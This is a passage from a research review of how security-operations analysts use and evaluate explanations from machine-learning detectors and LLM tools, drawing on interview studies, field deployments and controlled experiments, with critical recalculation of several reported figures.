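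Many participants also wanted to know more about the model as a whole than SHAP and LIME could show them. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had thought global explanations were for data scientists and had planned to hide such details. But one global fact that came up in the discussion of good alerts, the model's past performance, is useful for every alert because it gives an analyst a rough initial estimate of how likely the alert is to be correct.

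The other things participants wanted in a good alert were mostly context about the event. They wanted to know what kind of attack the detector was meant to detect, where in the network the sensor was, which traffic was internal, and what colleagues had concluded about earlier alerts of the same type. Above all, they wanted an alert they could act on. All ten participants worked for the same organisation and looked at a simple scan, so people dealing with malware or stolen accounts might want different things.

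### Stated preferences and actual use

People who like an idea in an interview may not use it at work. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, studied the cybersecurity department of a large international financial organisation, where an informal poll had suggested that few staff used the AI tools available to them. They interviewed six analysts, six data scientists who built models and three leaders, for an average of 45 minutes each. They used three pilot interviews only to improve the questions. On sensitive subjects, they also asked about colleagues' experiences, so that participants could describe a problem without admitting to it.

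The title comes from an analyst who said the team needed AI because there were too many events to check by hand. Other participants were also enthusiastic about its potential, but a data scientist thought analysts were sometimes afraid to say they weren't using all the models. The department collected feedback at formal meetings with managers present, and most of it came from the most experienced analysts. Developers who asked about their explanation tool at such a meeting might well be told it was useful even if no one had opened it.

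One reason analysts rarely used the models was that they found them hard to interpret, and Slavova and Zhauniarovich recommend simpler explanations. But one analyst said that nobody had told the analysts why a model existed, and another said that some models had created extra work and given poor results. Some analysts worked in three shifts and had little time for AI projects. The researchers diagrammed seven possible root causes, and acknowledge that the links between them are logical connections, not proven effects. If analysts avoid a model because of poor results or lack of time, explaining its output better won't make them use it.

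Interviews are still good at revealing constraints that a designer might not think of. One credible account of a SOC with approved playbooks is enough to show that automatic suggestions could cause conflict there. One account is also enough to show that some analysts can't see certain records, or only hear about a model once it is finished. Counts such as 16 out of 18 are much weaker evidence of how common a need is, because none of these studies sampled analysts at random.

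Preferences are even weaker evidence that an explanation improves decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) reports experiments in which people's preferences between explanation designs did not reliably predict how well they performed with the AI. It recommends using trust and preference ratings alongside measures of performance. For the address-blocking requirement, an analyst's rating could show whether the page was tolerable to use, but checking whether they blocked the right addresses would require their answers to the test cases.

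Researchers can also find needs by doing the work themselves. Banstola and colleagues decided what their AI agent should do partly by handling the same queue of alerts as the analysts. They combined field notes with the agent's logs and the analysts' final tickets, so they could compare what people said with what they did. They found that analysts differed in how much detail they wanted, how they liked reports organised and how they investigated. Interviews could have revealed only the differences that analysts were aware of and could put into words.

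## Whether analysts can state the reasons for their own decisions

Researchers who interview or survey analysts about the explanations they need assume that analysts know what they rely on when they judge an alert. Psychologists have long doubted that people know this about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people couldn't say what had changed their behaviour. In one, people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, but said they had held the new opinion all along. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons usually name a plausible cause instead of remembering the real one. Their answers are accurate mainly when the real cause is obvious.

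Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on what researchers ask and when. People can report what they are attending to at the moment, but a later question about motives may concern something they never attended to, so they have to infer an answer. Mental steps also become automatic with repetition, so an analyst who has closed the same type of alert a hundred times may have less to report.

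### Six real cases in 30 minutes

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested analysts' reasons directly in a field exercise with 12 full-time analysts from one SOC in German-speaking Europe. The researchers took six cases from the SOC's own systems, covering 24 alarms and more than 30,000 logged events. The cases were several weeks old so that the analysts wouldn't remember them. Two were real threats, and the other four were false alarms by the researchers' definition, which includes benign triggers.

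The analysts had their usual SIEM, case-management system and asset database, which lists what each machine does and who owns it. They couldn't talk to each other or use AI. They had 30 minutes, about five minutes per case, to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and write down their reasons as specifically as possible.

The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, got nine wrong and skipped three. Dismissing every case would have produced 48 correct verdicts but missed both threats, which the analysts recognised in 19 of 24 decisions. However, the researchers accepted the analysts' reasons for only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts. Another 35 came with a wrong or vague reason, and three came with none.

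Moosmann and colleagues report this result as three different percentages. The 22 decisions are 31% of all 72, 37% of the 60 correct verdicts, and 39% of the 57 correct verdicts that came with a written reason. In the abstract, they give 39% as a share of the explanations provided, although this figure leaves out any reasons written for wrong verdicts. The results for individual cases also add up to 23 accepted reasons, not 22.

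| Case | Researchers' label | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Accepted reasons |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with a server that controls malware | Real threat | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Real threat | 10 | 4 |

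### The vulnerability scan and the developer traffic

The scan came from a server running Nessus, a program that checks a company's own machines for weaknesses. The scan set off 15 alarms, but the asset database identified the server. All 12 analysts dismissed the case, and eight gave the scan as the reason. One of the rejected answers was "client access to the internet", which would fit much network traffic.

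The developer traffic consisted of outgoing connections that a firewall rule explicitly allowed. Eleven analysts dismissed it and the twelfth skipped it, but the only accepted reason was "developer test". One analyst instead wrote "download Ubuntu" (Ubuntu is an operating system). That wasn't strictly false, but this SOC normally investigates such downloads because they can hide malicious activity. The analyst was right about this alarm, but the same reasoning would lead them to dismiss a download that no rule allowed. An explanation for this type of alert might therefore need to enable the analyst to name the rule that permits the traffic and say whether it covers this machine.

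Many participants complained of missing information, but Moosmann and colleagues found that nearly everything the participants asked for, such as machines' roles and the owners of addresses, was in the logs or the asset database. The developer traffic may be an exception, since the researchers also say that interpreting it required business knowledge that the logs didn't contain. They recommend that alerts include machine roles, known business processes and recent changes. The exercise supports this recommendation but didn't test it.

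Neither experience nor confidence seemed to predict who gave good reasons. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest, while another who rated their SOC skills as low gave several good ones. But these are individual examples, and nobody had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, so the exercise couldn't show whether longer experience helps. The background data also seem to describe 14 participants rather than 12. The qualifications add up to 14 people, and the average confidence rating of 2.64 is possible with 14 whole-number ratings but not with 12.

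Correct verdicts did not reliably indicate good reasons. One analyst got all six verdicts right but gave only one accepted reason, while another got five right and gave four accepted reasons. Moosmann and colleagues describe their three top performers as comparing several log fields and checking them against the asset database, yet two of the three gave only two accepted reasons each, fewer than an analyst outside the group, who gave three.

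### Intuition, time pressure and strict marking

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided the correct verdicts, and some participants did say that the developer traffic simply felt normal. Luck probably contributed too, because a yes-or-no verdict is much easier to guess than a written reason. If the analysts had known the answer in 48 of the 72 decisions and guessed at random in the other 24, they would have got about 60 right. Luck would then account for about 12 of the 38 correct verdicts that lacked an accepted reason.

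Most participants said they needed more time, and 11 of the 12 used the full 30 minutes. Time pressure probably affected finding a cause more than writing it down, since an answer as short as "developer test" earned credit and only three correct verdicts had no reason. The Windows case alone contained 31,518 events. More time might not have helped everyone, because the analyst who finished in 18 minutes was among the three worst performers.

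The marking was also strict, because a reason had to show that the analyst understood the verdict or be useful to a colleague. The researchers rejected an answer saying that security software had recognised the script as malicious, which was true but would apply to any alarm from that software. The 35 rejected reasons therefore include vague statements as well as mistaken ones, and Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but expressed it badly.

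Three researchers coded the answers and initially agreed on 82% of their codes. If that figure covers all 72 decisions, they disagreed on about 13, which is a lot compared with the 22 reasons they accepted. One coder found the answer "developer test" too vague, but the coder with access to the SOC's internal information accepted it. If it had been rejected, there would have been no accepted reason for the developer traffic, and the results for individual cases would have added up to 22.

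The researchers may even have mislabelled one case. Windows computers regularly contact a Microsoft address to check that they are online, and Moosmann and colleagues class the alarm about this traffic as a trivial false positive. But in a footnote they write that the machine should never have sent the traffic, and they call the case "a true alarm". If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who dismissed the alarm were wrong and the other three were right. Correct verdicts would fall from 60 to 54, or 75%, and the two reasons accepted for this case would no longer count, but the gap between correct verdicts and accepted reasons would still be wide.

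With 12 analysts, differences between individual cases are much less certain. All 12 got the scan right, but only nine recognised the malware server. Only three analysts had different results on the two cases, and an exact calculation gives a 25% probability of such an uneven result if the cases were equally difficult. Moosmann and colleagues put that probability at about 8% and say chance can hardly explain the difference.

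The researchers could check what had caused an alarm but not what had led an analyst to a verdict, so the exercise didn't directly measure self-knowledge. An analyst who wrote that the traffic looked normal may have described their own thinking accurately and still received no credit. Another may have dismissed the scan out of habit and found the scanner's name only while looking for something to write. The exercise is good evidence that a correct verdict doesn't prove an analyst understands an alarm, but only indirect evidence about whether analysts can tell an interviewer what they rely on.

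### Recording analysts as they work

Recordings of analysts at work can help show whether they can state the reasons for their decisions. In a search that returned 257 documents, Moosmann and colleagues found only one closely comparable study. In *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (2025), Kersten, Darré and colleagues asked four analysts to think aloud while judging ten alerts each, and recorded their voices and screens. The analysts used a new tool that guided them through a set of checks. They took a median of ten minutes per alert and got 36 of 40 verdicts right.

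The researchers used the recordings to trace the four errors. One analyst dismissed a malware alert after finding nothing relevant in the half hour after it, but the tool's default search covered only 30 minutes either side of the alert. An interviewer probably wouldn't have learned this, because an analyst who hadn't noticed the limit couldn't have mentioned it. Kersten and colleagues didn't score the four analysts' reasons, so their results can't be compared directly with the 22 accepted reasons in the field exercise.

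In a second experiment, the researchers had students judge three alerts and select their reasons from a list. Eight students using the tool wrongly dismissed a real attack, although five of them had correctly noted a successful connection between the attacker and the victim. Those five had the opposite problem to the analysts who dismissed the developer traffic. The researchers suspect that the students didn't fully understand what this SOC considered worth escalating. A test of an explanation therefore needs to collect both verdicts and reasons, since people can get either one right without the other.

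*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, by Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), shows how analysts' habits can mislead a researcher about what information they need. Five analysts with about three months' experience thought aloud through 400 investigations. They often recalled that a type of alert was common, but they looked up its past frequency only once. Four other analysts, who received a tool with a ready-made history search, checked this history much more often. The effort of searching may have stopped the first group.

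One of the four analysts who had the tool said, "I don't really understand the attack", but dismissed the alert because no connection had succeeded. That is a sensible reason for a triage decision, even though it doesn't identify the cause. Researchers studying what tier-1 analysts need should therefore not mark such answers as failures just because a tier-2 analyst would need to know more.

Thinking aloud can also change the decisions researchers want to study. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested this with 24 students and four tasks. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles, but lowered it by 14 points when they added numbers in their heads. It also generally slowed them down. When students described their thoughts afterwards, they forgot some and invented others in all four tasks. Researchers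 who record analysts thinking aloud should therefore compare the analysts' verdicts and times with those from silent sessions.

### Combining interviews with observation and logs

Some security researchers already prefer observation for this reason. *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024) used six observation sessions to study threat hunters' strategies, on the view that interviews or surveys would struggle to capture them. In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), fieldworkers sketched workflows with analysts, which helped the analysts put unspoken knowledge into words. Interviews are still useful alongside these methods because a recording may show that an analyst skipped a record but not that they weren't allowed to open it.

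Suppose an analyst says they closed the finance laptop's alert because the upload went to an approved backup supplier. The system's logs can show whether they looked up the address before closing the alert, afterwards or not at all. If they never looked it up, they may have recognised the address or assumed that large uploads at night are backups. A recording of them thinking aloud could help tell which, and an interviewer could then ask about that moment instead of alerts in general.

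Even if the analyst opened the supplier's record, the record may not have affected the decision. To test this, researchers could show the alert to two similar groups of analysts and hide the supplier's name from one. If both groups closed the alert equally often, the name probably made little difference, whatever the analysts said about it. Warnecke and colleagues' fidelity test applies the same logic to explanations of a detector.

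## How analysts used explanation tools in working operations

Logs can also show whether analysts open the explanations they are given. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US kept such logs for a security team of 11 analysts in a large company. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team used SHAP explanations for a malware detector it already had.

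### The Sandia deployment

The detector classified PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. Analysts saw the result in the incident-tracking system, where they recorded their decisions. The explanation was in a separate file-scanning program, under a menu that analysts had to expand. It showed the ten features that had most influenced the result, with red bars for features that pointed to malware and green bars for features that pointed away from it.

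The researchers added code to the scanning program to record each time someone clicked on or hovered over the explanation. The incident-tracking system already recorded who viewed an alert, when, and whether anyone promoted it to an "event" for deeper investigation. The researchers matched the two sets of records to get a timeline for each file without taking up any of the analysts' time. The records don't show whether analysts read the explanations they clicked on or why they ignored others.

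The logs cover 36 days with an older explanation display and 43 days with the new one. In that time the detector triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events. They opened the old explanation in two of nine events and the new one in two of eight. With so few events, the true rate of use for the new display could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Nyre-Yu and colleagues give figures only for promoted events, so the rate for the other 2,817 alerts is unknown. Explanations might have helped analysts dismiss some of those.

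### Why 17 events can't settle accuracy or time

Nyre-Yu and colleagues write that the explanations didn't improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions, but they recorded only whether analysts agreed with the detector. Analysts agreed in 15 of the 16 events where the detector gave a definite answer. Someone opened an explanation in four events; analysts agreed with the detector in three of them, and the detector was uncertain in the fourth. Nobody independently checked which files were malicious, so the deployment can't show whether explanations raised or lowered accuracy.

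The figures for time are even less reliable. Events in which someone opened an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after it. Each average comes from two events, and the second combines one of 52 minutes with one of 1,396, almost a full day. Nyre-Yu and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unreliable. Their data also include an event from before the change that stayed open for 21 days, which the averages omit because nobody opened the explanation. Including every closed event reverses the result:

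| Minutes open | Old display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average, events with an opened explanation | 85 | 724 |
| Average, all closed events | 3,449 | 221 |
| Median, all closed events | 40 | 8 |

The lower rows don't show that the new display saved time either. An event can stay open overnight while nobody works on it, and analysts may open explanations mainly for difficult files, which take longer anyway.

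The researchers also sent the 11 analysts 16 questions about their trust in the tool and satisfaction with it, but only one replied. An earlier account of the deployment, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), nevertheless states in its abstract that the explanations increased trust. The 2022 version says only that they were intended to increase it.

### Why analysts seldom opened the explanations

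One possible reason is that the explanation was outside the main screen. In one of the eight later events, nobody opened the scanning program, so nobody could have seen the explanation. In five others, someone apparently opened the program but not the explanation. Ndichu and colleagues also name weak integration with analysts' tools as a persistent barrier to explainable AI in SOCs.

Some analysts said they hadn't used the explanation because they had missed the training, which was held on a single day. Missing the training can't fully explain this, because the team had opened the older display about as rarely.

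Analysts also had easier-to-use evidence, including the file itself and displays developers had designed around analysts' feedback. Other tools automatically blocked obvious malware, so the files that reached analysts were harder to classify, and accurate detectors often gave conflicting results for them. Knowing why one detector had labeled a PDF malicious wouldn't explain why another had labeled it benign, but inspecting the PDF might show which was right.

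Checking the model wasn't part of an incident handler's job. Nyre-Yu and colleagues had assumed that understanding why the model produced its output would help with triage, but they later called this a "false premise". They also think the analysts already trusted the detector enough not to question it.

Researchers can't tell from the logs how much location, training and content each contributed to analysts ignoring the explanations, and each problem has a different remedy. They could train everyone, then put the explanation on the main screen for a random half of alerts. If analysts still ignored it there, location and lack of training would be unlikely causes. For some alerts, the researchers could then replace the bars with the suspicious part of the PDF. If analysts opened that more often than the bars, they probably wanted evidence about the file and had little interest in checking the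 model.

### What the model's maintainers asked for

Nyre-Yu and colleagues next held hour-long interviews with three people who maintained the model. The maintainers checked it for wrong predictions and borderline cases, worked out whether each file was really malicious, and decided whether to add it to the training data.

All three wanted to know how confident the model was, which the display didn't show. They also asked for the total contribution of all the features toward each verdict, because the ten bars shown can mislead. Suppose a model starts at 0.50, the top ten features raise the score by 0.20, and 200 smaller ones lower it by 0.35. The final score is 0.35, which is closer to benign, but someone who sees only the ten bars would expect a malicious verdict.

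Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" could mean several things to anyone who hadn't built the model, and interviewees asked for definitions. They also asked for each feature's usual range of values, its importance across all files, and a way to find similar files. Some of this would suit model designers better than analysts. Another request, to show what in the file had triggered a feature, could help both groups. The display had no link back to the PDF, so an analyst who wanted to check a red bar had to find the evidence themselves.

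The interviews also revealed a possible feedback problem. The main maintainer trusted analysts' verdicts more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If maintainers use those verdicts as training labels, the model could be trained on its own errors, labelled as correct because an analyst accepted them. Interviews with three people from one organisation can't show how common this is, but any SOC that retrains on its own tickets could check for it.

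### When SHAP and LIME disagree

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, to give analysts two explanations at once. A model predicted whether each Python file implemented machine learning, to show analysts who test software which parts might need more testing. SHAP and LIME highlighted the words that counted for or against the prediction.

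SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong evidence for the prediction while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. The researchers had hoped that combining the methods would make the explanations more robust, but the contradictions confused people. Some analysts also expected SHAP and LIME to correct the model's mistakes by retraining it, which neither method does.

The highlighting did help people question the model. One asked whether it should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python programs. The model also gave one file an 87.4% score for machine learning, although the file's name suggests that it only used NumPy, a general library for numerical work. However, these are early impressions from demonstrations. Suh and colleagues hadn't done a formal evaluation, and they don't report how many people took part or how often the methods disagreed.

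Disagreement is common among people who use these methods professionally. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often encountered it. Most interviewees didn't compare the numbers themselves, since SHAP and LIME use different scales. They looked at whether the methods chose the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same direction. The simplest of the researchers' measures is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

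$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

For the finance laptop, suppose SHAP's top three features are the rare destination (+), the volume of data (+) and the known host (−), while LIME's are the volume (+), the rare destination (−) and the time of night (+). Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 0.67. Neither shared feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Only the volume has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 0.33. Feature agreement alone would not reveal the problem at Lincoln Laboratory, because two methods can choose the same words but give them opposite signs.

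SHAP and LIME can give contradictory explanations of the same alert even when both are calculated correctly, because SHAP compares the alert with an average case and LIME uses only inputs close to it. If the detector's score stops rising once an upload passes one gigabyte, SHAP can still give a four-gigabyte upload a large positive value. LIME may give it a value near zero, because changing four gigabytes to 3.9 doesn't change the score.

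Different versions of SHAP can also disagree, depending on how they fill in features treated as unknown. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, prove that conditional SHAP, which accounts for how features occur together, can give credit to features the model never uses. Suppose a malware detector uses one feature, which adds 0.40 to the score, and three unused features always match it. Conditional SHAP would give each of the four 0.10, and an analyst might investigate three features that had no effect on the score. Interventional SHAP, which treats features as independent, can produce the unrealistic combinations noted earlier.

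An analyst is unlikely to resolve such a conflict during triage. When Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. Designers should therefore use fidelity tests on the detector to choose a method before deployment, instead of leaving analysts to decide between two.

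### Scores that Navy analysts misread

Even a single score can be hard to use. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools* (2020), Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, most of them from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, observed six analysts from US Navy SOCs using two machine-learning tools. The analysts took part in a realistic exercise rather than live work, on a test network of about 1,000 addresses with simulated users. In each 75-minute session, a team attacked the network by planting malware, stealing an administrator's credentials, moving to other machines and copying data out. The analysts thought aloud as they investigated.

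One commercial malware detector gave each file a score from 1 to 10 and a confidence level. The confidence level was always 100%, so it didn't help analysts tell which scores were reliable. This led one analyst to ask, "Why trust this score?"

The other tool, Situ, gave network traffic an anomaly score. The researchers explained the scores before the session and answered questions, but only one of the six analysts later claimed to understand how Situ calculated them. One analyst investigated scores above a threshold they chose but ignored traffic that carried little data. Another realised that high scores could reveal successive steps of an attack but couldn't tell which scores to investigate. Some analysts didn't distinguish anomalous activity from malicious activity, the same gap Sommer and Paxson had described ten years earlier.

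On average, 57% of the activity that an analyst identified as malicious with Situ was benign, compared with 28% for the malware detector. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the malware detector labelled files as malicious itself, while Situ left that judgement to the analyst. Individual analysts' results are at most suggestive. The analyst who claimed to understand Situ's scores did best with it, finding four of the attackers' actions, and 43% of the activity they identified as malicious was benign. But the figure was 71% for another analyst, who checked which part of Situ's model had contributed most to a score.

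The analysts liked Situ anyway. When Oesch and colleagues asked whether they would use it at work, every comment was positive.

### Explaining the evidence

Newer deployments give analysts more help with the evidence and less with the detector's calculations. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The most common questions (31%) were about commands, typically what a command found in the logs would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about scripts and other code.

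Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer to see evidence and decide for themselves. Another possible explanation is that analysts saw little point in asking GPT-4 for a verdict, because it had no access to the company's systems and they weren't allowed to give it confidential data.

Use grew from four active analysts in the first month to 25 in February 2024, but it was uneven. One person asked roughly 600 of the questions, and 34 of the 45 analysts used the tool lightly. One stopped using it soon after getting two wrong answers in a row. The researchers had no data on whether the answers were correct or made investigations faster, so the logs show demand for this kind of explanation but not its effect on decisions.

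The AI agent in the university SOC had the access that GPT-4 lacked. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, and Banstola and colleagues compared each draft report with the one the analyst filed. At first, the agent presented its lookup results as text. The text was accurate, but analysts wouldn't accept it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. They used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks.

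The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. The language model could invent a sentence but not the screenshot, so analysts could check its claims against the screenshot. In the final four weeks, analysts used the agent for 48% of the SOC's tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports from this period. The timing suggests that easier checking mattered, but the researchers also revised the agent's instructions, and analysts learned to write their own. Three early tickets are also too few for a proper comparison.

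Analysts accepted the agent's evidence more readily than its conclusions. They used some or all of its text in 91% of tickets, but agreed with its verdict in 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. Of the 40 tickets where the agent was uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 concerned the same alert, about a type of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew how common this was at their university, but the agent lacked that information. An explanation of the agent's reasoning would have shown why it was uncertain, but would not have supplied the missing information.

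These figures measure acceptance, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. None of the 38 tickets that the agent called benign was ultimately classified as malicious. The agent may have missed nothing, or the analysts may have overlooked the same attacks. In one case the agent invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Any invented details that the analysts missed would count as successfully reused text.

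The evidence on time is also weak. Banstola and colleagues estimate time savings of 30–50% for the three main users, but the comparison relies on the analysts' estimates of how long tickets used to take. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the agent, compared with an estimated 15 without it. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes, compared with an estimated eight for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, so whether the agent saved time depends on which tickets that analyst chose to give it.

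*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, a second field study, reports a similar result at a company. Two researchers spent six months with its security team, developing language-model tools for jobs such as writing log searches and finding the causes of incidents. They report that the team moved from scepticism to sustained use. In both studies, the people who built the tools also judged their success and were available to fix whatever analysts disliked. A SOC that buys a finished product might see much less use.

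### Microsoft's priority factors

Microsoft has deployed a built-in explanation on a far larger scale. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe software that ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, for tens of thousands of customers. It treats each incident as a collection of components, such as a high-severity alert, a known attack technique or an important server, and adds up their scores:

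$$S(i)=\sum_c \text{rarity}(c)\times\text{frequency}(c,i).$$

$\text{frequency}(c,i)$ rises each time component $c$ appears in incident $i$, but by less each time. Rarity is roughly the logarithm of how unusual the component is across all customers, so a component found in 1 in 1,000 incidents counts about three times as much as one found in 1 in 10 incidents. Because rare activity is often harmless, Microsoft's security researchers can multiply a component's rarity by a factor between 0.1 and 2.

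Analysts see the highest-scoring components labelled as "priority factors". These are the largest terms in the sum, so no separate method is needed to estimate them. They can also describe the event in language an analyst would use. "Important server" explains the ranking and identifies what is at risk, which is more than most of the PDF features at Sandia offered.

Freitas and colleagues compared the new ranking with ordering by severity, using 473,000 daily queues. With the new ranking, analysts interacted with alert details 5.8% more and viewed them 17.5% more often. In a separate review across 1,000 organisations, experts endorsed 92.8% of the incidents ranked in the top ten. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, and more views don't necessarily mean better decisions. Analysts may have found more incidents worth investigating, or they may have needed to read more to understand the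 ones at the top. The order of the queue also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the priority factors.

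## Controlled experiments with fixed explanations

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to keep everything else the same, including the order of cases in the queue. They need people to judge comparable cases with no aid, with the model's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus an explanation. If they compare only unaided analysts with analysts who have both the prediction and the explanation, they can't tell which of the two helped.

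Researchers also need separate scores for cases where the detector was right and cases where it was wrong. In an invented example, analysts judge 100 alerts, and the detector is right about 90 of them.

| Information shown | Correct when the detector is right (of 90) | Correct when the detector is wrong (of 10) | Correct overall (of 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert only | 72 | 7 | 79 |
| Alert and verdict | 81 | 5 | 86 |
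| Alert, verdict and explanation | 86 | 3 | 89 |

The explanation raises analysts' overall accuracy from 86% to 89%, but they accept seven of the detector's ten errors instead of five. If each of the five extra correct verdicts saves a needless investigation and the two extra errors are missed attacks, the SOC is probably worse off.

The average also depends on how often the detector is right. In the example, the explanation adds 5.6 percentage points to accuracy when the detector is right and takes away 20 when it is wrong. If the detector is right for a share $a$ of alerts, the overall change is

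$$0.056\,a-0.20\,(1-a),$$

which is positive only when $a$ is above about 0.78. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation just because one used a worse detector.

### Spam judgements by 200 online participants

Some of the researchers behind the live trial at Sandia had first tested SHAP explanations on spam. For *Sage Advice?* (2021), Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers described 102 emails by 13 yes-or-no features, such as whether the email contained a link or spelling errors, and trained a random forest that classified 99 of them correctly. They chose 40 spam and 40 legitimate emails from those 99.

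Each participant judged all 80 emails, seeing information about each one and the model's verdict. For 16 emails, the verdict came without an explanation. For the other 64, participants also saw the three or seven most important features, in a graph or a table. The model was right 50% of the time for one group of participants and 88% for the other.

Explanations didn't make participants more accurate, with either number of features or in either format. Participants took longer with the seven-feature table than with the verdict alone. Those who had the better model made more correct decisions and were better at noticing when it had wrongly classified a legitimate email as spam.

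Missed spam had the opposite pattern. When the model wrongly called spam legitimate, participants were more likely to agree with it if they saw more features, especially in the 88% group. This would barely change that group's overall accuracy. Each participant in the group saw only one missed spam email among the 16 in each display, so even a 20-point drop in accuracy on missed spam would lower the average by only 1.25 points. The finding for this group therefore also rests on very few decisions per person.

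Stites and colleagues conclude that trust in the model had the largest impact on the decision process. Participants with little trust in the model took longer to decide, whether or not they agreed with its verdict, but trust did not affect how often they followed it.

The researchers created the model's errors by reversing correct verdicts and leaving the features and their importance values unchanged, so a participant could see "not spam" next to features that had produced a "spam" verdict. A genuine SHAP explanation can't contradict the score in this way, because its values add up to the score. People may have accepted more of these reversed verdicts because a longer explanation looked more thorough, or because the display didn't make the contradiction obvious.

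The reversed emails were also easy for the model to classify. Someone who called an email spam whenever the sender and address didn't match would have got 72 of the 80 right. Real detectors tend to fail on less obvious cases, so people might catch fewer of their errors than they caught in this experiment.

The online workers had little at stake, which could have exaggerated their reliance on the model. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies that looked for overreliance. The four that found no overreliance all tested domain experts on realistic tasks, whereas five of those that found it used Mechanical Turk workers. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy cases an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Effort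 also affected reliance in an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where the 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work.

*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* reports an online experiment with 489 lay participants, in which guidance based on an email's own features worked better than generic advice about phishing. The control group received the generic advice rather than a model's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show what the features would add to a verdict.

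### Fraud analysts and placebo explanations

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review online purchases that a retailer's model could neither clearly accept nor clearly reject. As in alert triage, the analysts had to decide quickly about items that a model had flagged. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally the data and score with an explanation. The explanation listed six features chosen by one of three attribution methods, SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter.

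The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57–60% with the score and an explanation. Explanations seemed to recover some of the accuracy lost when the score was added, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had made half the purchases fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, and the analysts approved about three-quarters of them.

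Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. The fraud rate was now 15%, as in the retailer's data, and analysts could escalate a purchase to a senior colleague. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition. Two new conditions used placebo explanations, one made of randomly chosen features and the other of irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

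| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time (seconds) | Revenue lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
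| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

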